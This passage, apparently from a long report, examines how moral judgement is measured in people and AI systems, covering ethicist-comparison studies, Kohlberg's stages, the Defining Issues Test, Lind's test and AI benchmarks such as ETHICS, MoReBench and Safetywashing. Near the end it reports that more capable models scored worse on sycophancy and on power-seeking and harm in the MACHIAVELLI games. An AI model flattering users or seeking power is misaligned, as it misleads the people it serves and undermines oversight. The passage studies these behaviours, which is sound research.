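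*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compares AI advice with a professional ethicist's, a more demanding comparison than first-year students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage.

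Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example so that the two sets of advice would be similar in style. When readers had to choose the more useful advice, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Academics and clergy who specialise in ethics chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, and the result is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one in either direction.

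Together, these experiments are good evidence that readers found the advice of models from 2023 and 2024 about as good as a well-known ethicist's, but weaker evidence that it was as good. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Appiah may have thought hard about an answer that a paid rater, reading quickly, finds difficult to accept. Marcus sees no reason to trust the rater over Appiah. Terwiesch, who ran one of the experiments, adds that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that its ethical advice is good. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the models' perceived superiority to their style.

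Readers' opinions of an adviser also depend on who they think is speaking. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 72.6% of participants wanted a human adviser when they had seen only the dilemma. This fell to 53.2% among people who read both pieces of advice with labels saying who wrote them, and to 46.3% among people who read the same advice without labels, a difference of about seven percentage points between the two groups. Garcia and colleagues similarly found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed a machine had made, whether or not it had.

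Perceived expertise still matters for one part of the job, because an adviser whom nobody believes won't help Maria. But a hospital that chose its advisers by perceived expertise would hire Ana, partly for her charm.

### Imitation, context and pluralism

Haas and colleagues' 2026 roadmap in *Nature* gives three reasons why good answers are not enough to show that a language model is morally competent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls them the facsimile problem, moral multidimensionality and pluralism.

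The facsimile problem is the worry that a model only imitates moral reasoning. Joshua May, one of the roadmap's contributors, says in UAB Reporter (2026) that tests should therefore use cases the models haven't seen, including some designed to catch a model that is guessing what the examiner wants. One suggested case is a deliberately confusing story about artificial insemination, in which a father becomes his own half-brother. It might mislead a model that has only learned which words usually go with "wrong". These cases soon stop being new, though, because anything researchers publish can end up in the next model's training data.

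Multidimensionality means that many considerations interact. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but is fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap recommends changing relevant and irrelevant details one at a time to see which alter the answer. This is the best available test of whether a model responds to the right reasons, but the number of versions grows quickly. If Maria's case has ten details that could each go either way, it has 2^10 = 1,024 versions. Examiners can try only a sample, and because the effect of one detail may depend on the others, the versions they skip might be the most informative.

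The third problem is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. A recommendation about Maria that suits a Belgian hospital might seem cold in a country where families expect to make medical decisions together. May and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the problem slightly differently, as one model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without having a stable one of its own. A good adviser might need to adapt to where she is while keeping a stable moral viewpoint of her own.

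### With moral facts and without them

Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni make a more fundamental objection in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. It makes sense for image recognition because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows a cat. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is, because there is no agreed moral truth to score it against and philosophers still dispute whether such truth exists. A test presented as a measure of ethics will instead measure agreement with the values of whoever supplied the answers. They would rather researchers talked about values, because people will then naturally ask whose values they are.

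This is a good reason to distrust any single number meant to measure how ethical an adviser is, but it has less force against narrower tests. A geneticist can still mark Ben's summary of the facts, and a logician can find a contradiction in his argument. Lazar asks whether a response is reasonable, meaning that it is well argued and falls within a socially acceptable range, which avoids the need for one true answer. But this test would have counted Lay's views as unreasonable in 1738, because they were outside the range that was socially acceptable then.

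If moral realism is true, agreement with the public, the experts or later generations is evidence of being right, but all three could be wrong together. How much weight each deserves depends on whether there is some reason to expect that group to have found the truth. Consistency is still a minimum requirement, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be true. Stability is too, because renumbering the options doesn't change the facts about Maria. Coverage is also useful evidence, because people who overlook relevant facts are less likely to reach the truth. Perceived expertise counts only if readers can recognise good reasoning.

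If realism is false, the result depends on what replaces it. Suppose moral claims are true only relative to a society's standards. Agreement then matters much more, because an adviser has nothing beyond those standards to match. But a society's majority can misapply its own standards. In 1688, Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned against slavery by appealing to the rule of treating others as you would want to be treated, which their slave-owning neighbours also professed. So even a relativist has a reason to mark Lay above his neighbour.

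If moral claims instead express attitudes, no survey can show that an attitude is correct. But people can still want an adviser who is consistent, notices what they would care about, and gives the same answer when the options are renumbered. Later generations' opinions would just be more attitudes, though some people might respect them for resting on more experience. Consistency, stability and coverage therefore keep some value on all of these views. Depending on the view, agreement is evidence of correctness, something like the standard of correctness itself, or of little importance.

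### Marking without an answer key

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to test only what an AI agent needs whatever its values are. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans put agents in situations with two defensible options and measured four properties of their choices. Verdict stability means that rewording the situation doesn't change how often the agent picks each option. Monotonicity means that as the stakes rise, the agent's choices shift in only one direction, if at all. Decisiveness means that the agent doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin. Pareto viability means that the agent picks an option if everyone affected prefers it and the relevant authorities permit it.

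For the middle two, they repeat each situation many times and record the share of trials, p, in which the agent takes a particular action. Suppose an agent handles Maria's case at five levels of cancer risk and sends the letter in 10%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 90% of trials. Its rate has moved by 20 + 10 + 40 + 30 = 100 points in total but has ended only 80 points from where it began, so M is 80/100 = 0.8, before a small correction for chance. Decisiveness is

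D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p)

which comes to 0.37 here, a low score, because several of the rates are not far from a coin toss. If c is the share of clear cases in which the agent picks the option that everyone prefers, then P = 2c − 1, so guessing earns zero. The overall score is

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4)

With S at 0.9 and P at 1, this agent would score about 0.72. The formula multiplies the four scores, so an agent that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall.

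Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three situations: a chemical leak, a sales call with a confused elderly customer, and a bank customer's question about data. Each model made 10,500 decisions. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Changing only the wording shifted the rate for eight of the nine models by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation, and by 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one situation didn't predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 at the bank.

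They conclude that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that anyone could align with human values. Three scripted situations, each ending in a single yes-or-no decision, are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and newer models have replaced several of the nine tested. But the result is hard to attribute to a dispute about values, because no moral theory makes the right response to a chemical leak depend on how the report is phrased.

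The four measures are almost neutral between moral views. At the bank, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the customer nearly everything and Kimi K2.6 mostly followed its instructions to hold back, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Because of this neutrality, an agent can also do well by being rigid, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that always kept patients' secrets would have perfect stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, and would lose marks only if it stayed silent after Josef, Maria and the hospital had all asked it to speak. The four measures also conflict with some other measures of success. A model that copied an evenly divided public, by answering each way half the time, would represent public opinion perfectly but score zero for decisiveness.

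Even the fourth measure, Pareto viability, requires someone to decide who is affected. In 1738, the buyer and the seller of a slave in Philadelphia would both have wanted the sale to go ahead, and the law permitted it. An adviser who approved the sale would have received full marks if the examiner had not counted the enslaved person among those affected.

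## What do tests of moral judgement measure in people?

Psychologists were scoring people's moral judgement decades before anyone tested chatbots. Because people disagree about verdicts, most of these psychologists scored the reasons people gave for their verdicts. This let them avoid deciding the right answer to each case, though they still had to decide which reasons were better. The best known of the many tests that Martin and colleagues found are by Lawrence Kohlberg, James Rest and Georg Lind.

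### Kohlberg's interview

Kohlberg, an American psychologist, gave people dilemmas and asked them what the character should do and why. In the most famous one, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that would save his dying wife. A scorer matched each explanation to one of six stages. The score depended on the reasons, not the verdict, so someone at any stage could argue for either side. The table applies the stages to Maria's case.

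| Stage | What counts | A reason to tell Maria | A reason to keep Josef's secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | The doctors could get into trouble if she dies | The doctors could get into trouble for talking |
| 2 | Fair exchange and advantage | She would do the same for Josef | Josef gave his family history in return for silence |
| 3 | Relationships and approval | A caring doctor would warn her | A loyal doctor wouldn't betray a patient |
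| 4 | Law and social order | Doctors have a duty to prevent serious harm | Nobody could rely on rules that doctors broke at will |
| 5 | Rights and fair procedures | Everyone has a right to basic protection | Society agreed on confidentiality by a fair process |
| 6 | Principles acceptable from every position | Anyone who might turn out to be Maria would want to know | Anyone who might turn out to be Josef would want control of his secrets |

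Kohlberg based Stage 6 on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Kohlberg thought that people in every culture go through the stages in the same order, without skipping any or going back, though many stop partway. He also thought that the later stages are morally better. The order alone couldn't show this, because people can also change in predictable ways for the worse, as their eyesight usually does with age. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) acknowledge in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that many moral philosophers found the theory too partial to Rawls.

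The interviews rarely produced Stage 5 or 6 reasoning in any country. This was awkward for Kohlberg because he had defined the sequence from the point of view of the highest stages. One possible explanation is that many people can recognise a principled argument but can't come up with one in an interview. McDowell's example of a kind person, who sees what a situation calls for but can't explain it very well, would get a low score.

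Rest and colleagues suggest in *DIT2* (1999) that people asked in interviews to explain their judgements may also repeat whatever they have understood psychologists to be saying. They noticed that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, while those of the psychologist Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. Two other researchers reported interviewees who said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all.

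### The Defining Issues Test

In the 1970s Rest developed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). The original version has six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each followed by 12 questions someone might consider when deciding what to do. One question for Heinz's dilemma is "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld", a Stage 4 consideration. Test-takers rate how important each question is and then rank the top four.

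Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, explain how this becomes a P score, which measures how much weight someone gives to "principled" questions from Stages 5 and 6. A principled question earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth. That makes 10 points per dilemma and 60 in total, so

P = 100 × (points for principled questions) / 60

Suppose someone ranks principled questions first and fourth in three dilemmas, and ranks just one principled question, in second place, in each of the other three. They get 3 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 24 points, and their P score is 40. The highest possible score is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four principled questions.

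People taking Rest's test might choose whatever sounds most impressive, so it includes some grand but meaningless questions to catch them. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau also asked junior high school students to answer like someone with high principles of justice, but they couldn't raise their scores. Presumably they couldn't tell which questions were the principled ones, which suggests that at that age the test measures understanding and not just a wish to look good.

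The P score leaves out the ratings and all responses to the lower-stage questions. A newer score, N2, adds a measure of how much higher someone rates questions from Stages 5 and 6 than questions from Stages 2 and 3. In four studies of ethics teaching, with 502 participants in total, N2 showed the improvement more clearly than P.

But Rest and colleagues had tried dozens of formulas and kept the one that best produced the results their theory predicted. Although this is a sensible way to find a sensitive score, it makes those results weaker evidence for the theory, because the researchers would have dropped a formula that gave disappointing results.

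### The Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind, a German psychologist, thought that someone could prefer high-minded reasons without being able to use them fairly. *Relation between Social Conservatism* explains that his theory treats people's moral orientations as separate in principle from their ability to reason, though the two always occur together in life. He measured this ability by testing whether people can recognise a good argument for the side they disagree with.

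His Moral Competence Test has two dilemmas. In one, workers break into their company's offices to find proof that managers are listening in on them, and in the other, a doctor helps a dying woman to end her life. Test-takers say whether the character was right, then rate six arguments for the action and six against it from −4 to +4, with one argument from each stage on each side. The C score is

C = 100 × (variation between stages) / (total variation)

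Variation here means the sum of the squared differences between each of a person's ratings and their average rating. Suppose Dora and Emil both think the doctor was right, and each rates only four arguments.

| Argument | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, for the doctor | −1 | 1 |
| Stage 2, against the doctor | −3 | −3 |
| Stage 5, for the doctor | 3 | 3 |
| Stage 5, against the doctor | 1 | −1 |

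Dora's and Emil's ratings both average zero, with a total variation of 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. Dora's averages for the two stages are −2 and 2, so the variation between stages is 4 × 2² = 16 and her C score is 80. Emil's averages are −1 and 1, which gives 4 × 1² = 4 and a C score of 20. Dora prefers the Stage 5 arguments whichever side they support, while Emil mostly prefers arguments for his own side.

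An ethics adviser needs Dora's ability, because she has to take Josef's reasons seriously even while advising against him. But the C score doesn't depend on which stage a person prefers. If Dora had swapped her ratings so that she preferred Stage 2 arguments on both sides, she would still have scored 80. Someone who cared only about avoiding punishment could also get an excellent score if they applied that standard consistently to both sides.

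Rest and colleagues tried this kind of score on DIT data and found it no better than the P score. They think it shows how settled a person's outlook is rather than how good it is. A study that gave Lind's test to 772 Americans fits this interpretation. After controlling for which stages people preferred, higher C scores were associated with more dogmatism and less democratic attitudes. Across three studies, Faiciuc (2023) found that Lind's test reflected impartial benevolence less well than a rival questionnaire.

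### Do the scores behave as they should?

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Nobody has an independent measure of moral judgement to compare the DIT with, so researchers check whether its scores follow the patterns expected of a measure of moral judgement.

Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores, in samples ranging from junior high school students to people with doctorates. In a review covering 755 college students, scores rose by 0.8 standard deviations between the first and final years. If scores follow a bell curve, the average final-year student would score higher than about 79% of first-years. Courses in which students discussed dilemmas raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations, while scores in comparison groups rose by 0.09.

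We would expect all of this if the DIT measured moral judgement. But vocabulary also grows with education, and students may become more used to agreeing with their lecturers, either of which could raise their scores. The results from the dilemma courses are more persuasive because those courses taught ethics specifically, though their students may also have learned what kind of answer a teacher likes.

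Evidence on the order of the stages is mixed. *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* (Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, 1984) tested 234 people in three age groups and found no clear sign of the stages. *Stages of moral judgment development* analysed 55,319 completed tests and found that the order in the data fitted the theory well. The second study deserves more weight because it is much larger, but it doesn't show that people who prefer the later stages are better judges.

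Part of the evidence that the Defining Issues Test (DIT) measures good moral judgement is who gets the highest scores. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in political science and philosophy did so well on early versions that James Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. Their scores support the test only if such people are good at moral judgement.

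The theory behind the scale also favours some moral philosophies over others. Rest and colleagues call the highest kind of thinking "postconventional" and define it as appealing to ideals that people can share and debate. They say that nearly all modern moral philosophies qualify, but they exclude Nietzsche, views based on claims to know God's will, and emotivism, the view that moral claims only express approval or disapproval. An emotivist could give the hospital excellent advice about Maria and still hold a theory that Rest and colleagues classify as less developed.

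### Answering as a radical

In one of the original dilemmas, students occupy a university building to protest against the Vietnam War. The principled questions appeal to things such as due process and basic rights. The British psychologist Nicholas Emler suspected that the P score largely measured left-wing politics.

In 1983 Emler, Renwick and Malone published an experiment in which students took the DIT as themselves and then again as a conservative or a radical would. Right-wing and moderate students got higher P scores when they answered as radicals. If the P score measures an ability that people develop, students with low scores shouldn't be able to get high ones just by pretending. The researchers concluded that differences in moral reasoning between adults are mostly differences in political outlook.

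Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, tested Emler's interpretation again in a different political culture, with 75 politically active students and graduates, and the results supported it. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), which is about research on accountants' ethics, reports another experiment that found political bias in the test.

In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) replied to a later experiment by Emler's group. They agreed that instructions can change people's scores, but argued that this is not direct evidence of what the test measures when people answer as themselves. Their reply is weaker for students who raised their scores than for those who lowered them, since anyone can fail a test deliberately.

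Hau's results suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. His young students couldn't fake a high score but Emler's university students could, so people may first have to learn to understand the principled questions. Among adults who understand them, political views may strongly influence who ranks them first. If so, the P score measures understanding in fourteen-year-olds, but something closer to priorities in graduates.

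Rest and colleagues accept that DIT scores are related to political attitudes, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65. They compare this to height and weight, which are correlated but distinct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is between 16% and 42%. So most of the variation in DIT scores isn't shared with political attitudes, at least as the questionnaires measure them.

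But they also list the link with political attitudes as one of their seven signs that the test is valid, and a critic can use this link as evidence against the test. For example, a conservative adviser might want to keep Josef's secret because medicine depends on rules that patients can rely on. Many experienced advisers would think this a good reason, but ranking it first would earn her no points because it is a Stage 4 reason.

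### Moral judgement or verbal ability?

The psychologist David Lykken had asked whether the DIT measures anything apart from verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, examined this in two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the DIT than their average peers and college freshmen four or five years older. Their advantage appeared to come from verbal ability, not from any of the other psychological qualities studied. The researchers found no support for the idea that the DIT measures something distinct from verbal ability.

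Aristotle thought that young people could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, which takes years of experience. The comparison with the freshmen suggests that either he was wrong about very clever teenagers or DIT scores don't depend much on what experience teaches.

Rest's group answered with a review of more than 20 studies, which Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry published in 1999. They argued that DIT scores predict outcomes such as professional decisions even after researchers take verbal ability and general intelligence into account. The standard way to do this is with a partial correlation. If x is the DIT score, y is the outcome and z is verbal ability, it is

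(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the DIT correlates 0.3 with the quality of people's professional decisions and 0.5 with verbal ability, and that verbal ability correlates 0.4 with the quality of the decisions. The partial correlation is then

(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √(0.75 × 0.84) ≈ 0.13

With these invented numbers, more than half of the DIT's apparent usefulness would disappear. The rest might reflect moral judgement, but it might also reflect verbal ability, because a short vocabulary test measures verbal ability imperfectly and controlling for the score removes only part of its effect.

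Researchers tested 61 late adolescents and young adults in 1977 and again in 1979, and their scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) rose even after the researchers controlled for verbal ability. The sample was small, but this is some evidence that moral judgement scores can rise as people grow up for reasons other than better verbal ability.

Rest and colleagues also report a correlation of over 0.6 between the DIT and tests of how well people understand moral arguments. They treat this as support for the DIT, since people have to understand a principled argument before they can prefer it. Sanders and colleagues would expect the same correlation, because understanding arguments takes verbal ability.

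The objections about politics and about verbal ability are harder to answer together than separately. If a study controls for verbal ability and finds that the DIT still predicts opinions about abortion or free speech, the DIT might be measuring politics. If another study controls for politics and finds that the DIT still predicts performance on a difficult professional exercise, verbal ability could explain the result. A convincing study would control for both at once, with good measures of each, and use an outcome that isn't itself a political opinion.

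### Intelligence and cooperation

Experiments with simple games largely avoid the reading problem, because players only choose between two options. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

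Repeating the game changes this. Suppose there is a probability δ of another round after each one, and your partner will cooperate until you defect and then never again. Your expected totals are

Always cooperate: 3 / (1 − δ)

Always defect: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.75, cooperating earns 12 and defecting earns 8. But players have to look past the 5 points they could have immediately.

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar, and had the members of each group play repeated games with each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), reports that both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose to almost 100%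 in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. Intelligence had a strong effect in games where short-run gains led to long-run losses.

Proto and colleagues also compared groups that differed in conscientiousness or agreeableness, and found that both traits affected cooperation only temporarily. Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts cooperativeness better than conscientiousness does* (2019) comments that agreeable people cooperate more at first but lack the strategic ability and consistency of people with higher IQs.

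These results matter to anyone who wants a cooperative society, but they are weaker evidence about ethical competence, because a completely selfish player who could do the sum above would cooperate too. A follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, supports this more cynical reading. Players who were told about each other's intelligence cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma, and more intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower ability. In one version of another game, where both players gain by agreeing on an option but each prefers a different one, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred option.

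Intelligence also seems to have little to do with the "dark" personality traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends). A 2013 meta-analysis led by Ernest O'Boyle combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between these traits and general mental ability. However, much of this research relies on self-report questionnaires, and a clever manipulator might not admit to manipulating people.

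### Gardner's refusal

The psychologist Howard Gardner divided intelligence into several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and interpersonal. In his 1999 book *Intelligence Reframed*, he considered adding a moral intelligence but decided against it.

Gardner distinguished intelligence from morality mainly because an intelligence is a capacity that people can use well or badly, whereas calling someone moral is praise. He would credit both Goethe and Goebbels with linguistic intelligence because they were masters of German, though Goethe used it to write great literature and Goebbels used it to spread hatred. He thought that being moral has more to do with a person's character and will than with how they process information.

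Gardner's argument is convincing about moral conduct but less so about moral judgement, which someone could use for bad ends, just as they could use language. A con artist who can tell what a decent person would feel obliged to do is better at robbing decent people. If that skill counts as moral judgement, the argument doesn't rule out an intelligence for it. Gardner would presumably reply that interpersonal intelligence already covers what the con artist knows.

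### Do philosophers judge better?

If moral judgement is a skill that people can learn, those who study moral problems for a living should be better at it, or at least harder to sway with irrelevant details. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested this on professional philosophers and academics from other fields.

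One of their cases was a version of a well-known scenario about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the usual version, some people choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others choose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The options are the same in both wordings, but people tend to choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

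In the other case, the runaway trolley, the order of the questions can affect people's answers. People who have just thought about pushing someone off a bridge tend to be less willing to divert the trolley than people who consider diverting it first.

The wording and order of the cases substantially affected philosophers' judgements, and affected them no less than those of other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among those who already knew the trolley problem, said they had a stable opinion about it, or claimed expertise on these issues. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had already reported in 2012 that philosophers were as subject to order effects on familiar moral dilemmas as non-philosophers were.

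This counts against the idea that philosophical training makes people's moral judgements more reliable. A hospital can't assume that an adviser with a doctorate in ethics will give the same advice whether the doctors describe Maria's chance of getting womb cancer or her chance of avoiding it.

Still, philosophers became interested in trolley cases because they pull people in two directions, so small influences may matter more there than in most of an adviser's work. Training might also help with skills the experiment didn't test, such as explaining a judgement or finding a contradiction between two judgements.

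The experiment is weak evidence about intelligence, because philosophers and other academics probably don't differ much in it. But philosophers were among the people with the highest P scores on the DIT, and they were no steadier than other academics on these cases. So ranking principled considerations first and resisting irrelevant wording seem to be different abilities, and the P score measures only the first.

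### What a correlation with intelligence could mean

Suppose that a test of moral judgement correlates 0.4 with intelligence. Two explanations could easily both be true. The first is that ethics draws on intelligence. The adviser, for example, has to work out how likely Maria is to have the syndrome, keep several people's interests in mind and see what a principle implies. The second is that the test is full of long sentences, which intelligent people read better.

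Researchers could try to separate these explanations by writing several versions of each dilemma, varying the difficulty of the language and the number of considerations. If the correlation with intelligence mostly disappeared in the plainly worded versions, the test would largely have been measuring reading. If the correlation remained in those versions and grew with the number of considerations, intelligence would be helping people with the ethical problem itself.

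Even if all of the correlation came from ethics, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that intelligence leaves much of the variation in moral judgement unexplained. If both scores follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the better moral judge about 63% of the time.

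## How do AI systems score, and do their scores rise with general ability?

If ethical competence is part of general ability, AI systems that do better at mathematics, science and reading should also do better on tests of ethics. When researchers give the same systems both kinds of test, scores on some ethics tests rise almost in step with general ability, while scores on others hardly change. On two tests of behaviour, the more capable systems did worse.

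### ETHICS and the capability score

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short questions about everyday life. Its sections cover justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Many questions have only two possible answers. For example, one might ask whether "she came home early" is a reasonable excuse for not watering a neighbour's plants.

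ETHICS is now mostly of historical interest. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) warn that models are approaching the maximum scores on tests of this kind and may have seen the questions during training. But ETHICS has helped researchers work out what such tests measure.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many tests of AI safety really measure general ability. To find out, they needed a single number for each model's ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model:

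capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so if all 12 tests counted equally, each weight would be 1/√12, or about 0.29. A model one standard deviation above average on every test would then score 12 × 0.29 ≈ 3.5. Ren and colleagues list scores from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

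A single general factor, similar to the g factor in human intelligence, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores on the 12 tests.

They then checked whether the models came in the same order on ETHICS. Suppose five models rank first to fifth in capability, and the top two swap places on ETHICS. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

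1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Among the real models, capability scores and scores on the ETHICS benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.822. Another test of general ability would be expected to correlate with capability about as strongly. The capability score accounts for 71% of the variation in the 12 tests behind it, so a typical one of those tests should correlate with it at about √0.71 ≈ 0.84.

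Scores on ETHICS rise with general ability, but ETHICS is hard to distinguish from a test of general ability. A model that reads badly will misunderstand a question about an excuse, just as a teenager with a small vocabulary may struggle with the Defining Issues Test. Knowing which excuses people accept is also a kind of general knowledge. A company could therefore present a larger model's higher ETHICS score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

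Two other tests gave the opposite result, in that more capable models tended to behave worse. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games in which researchers record how often a model seeks power or causes harm. The other test measures sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to prefer. With both tests scored so that higher means better behaviour, the correlations with capability were −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI and −66.8% for sycophancy.

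The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same, at −65.6%, in models without the extra training that turns a raw language model into a pleasant chat assistant, which suggests that this training is not the cause. The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker than it looks because it depends on ranking models whose scores differed little. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

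Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge while the other two measure what a model tends to do. They add that researchers should check this for each new test instead of relying on the distinction.

### How MoReBench scores an answer

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built *MoReBench* to score the reasons behind an answer, which ETHICS ignores when it marks answers right or wrong. It has 1,000 cases, each ending in a choice between two actions. In 59% of them a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act. Some cases come from collections of everyday dilemmas, and others from ethics research, debating competitions and case studies based on the news. The researchers used a language model to make some cases harder by adding complications such as time pressure and conflicting loyalties.

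Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote between 20 and 49 criteria for each case, 23,018 in total. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, excluding zero. A +3 criterion describes something without which an answer is fundamentally flawed, and a −3 criterion describes a fault serious enough to make it harmful or invalid. A second expert reviewed each list.

In one case, a climbing team is close to a Himalayan summit where it could collect valuable medical data. Alex, the strongest climber, seems confused and may have altitude sickness. Maya, a physiologist and Alex's friend, wants to go on. The table shows four of the 20 criteria and how a hypothetical answer might score on them.

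| Criterion | Weight (p) | The answer | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs at least two competing values | +3 | Does this | +1 |
| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Does this | +1 |
| Considers the risk to grant funding | +2 | Doesn't mention it | −1 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 | Doesn't recommend it | +1 |

The score is

s = Σ sgn(p) · r · p / Σ |p|

where sgn(p) is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, so it simply removes the minus signs. The formula makes sense only if r is +1 when an answer satisfies a criterion, which for a negative weight means avoiding the fault. Here the score is

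s = (3 + 3 − 2 + 3) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 3) = 7/11 ≈ 0.64

Chiu and colleagues say that their scale runs from 0 to 100, but this formula runs from −1 to +1. Their appendix on the formula explains why they prefer it to an older one and gives no conversion. The published scores fit

100 × (s + 1) / 2

which gives our answer 82. This is the same as the share of the total weight that the answer satisfied, 9/11. GPT-5, for example, satisfied roughly 59% of the criteria in its thinking and has a published score of 61.3. Without the conversion, it would have scored about 19.

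As with any checklist, an answer's score depends mainly on how much of the list it covers. The weights of the Himalayan criteria add up to 51, counting negative weights as positive, so an answer that recommended leaving Alex on the mountain but was otherwise perfect would still score 94. An answer that said only "Turn back now, because Alex could die" would probably score about 25.

Because there were so many criteria to mark, the researchers used a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to decide whether each answer met each criterion. To check its marking, two experts also marked the answers to 100 cases. The model's lowest score for agreement with an expert in any category was 76.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. The lowest score between the two experts was 72.9. So the model seems to mark about as well as a philosopher, although the experts disagreed with each other quite often.

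### Scores by dimension

Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions. Chiu and colleagues scored both each model's final answer and its thinking, the text it produces before answering. The table gives the average share of criteria that 14 models from 2025 satisfied.

| Dimension | Thinking | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | 53.6% | 72.1% |
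| Logical process | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 85.1% |

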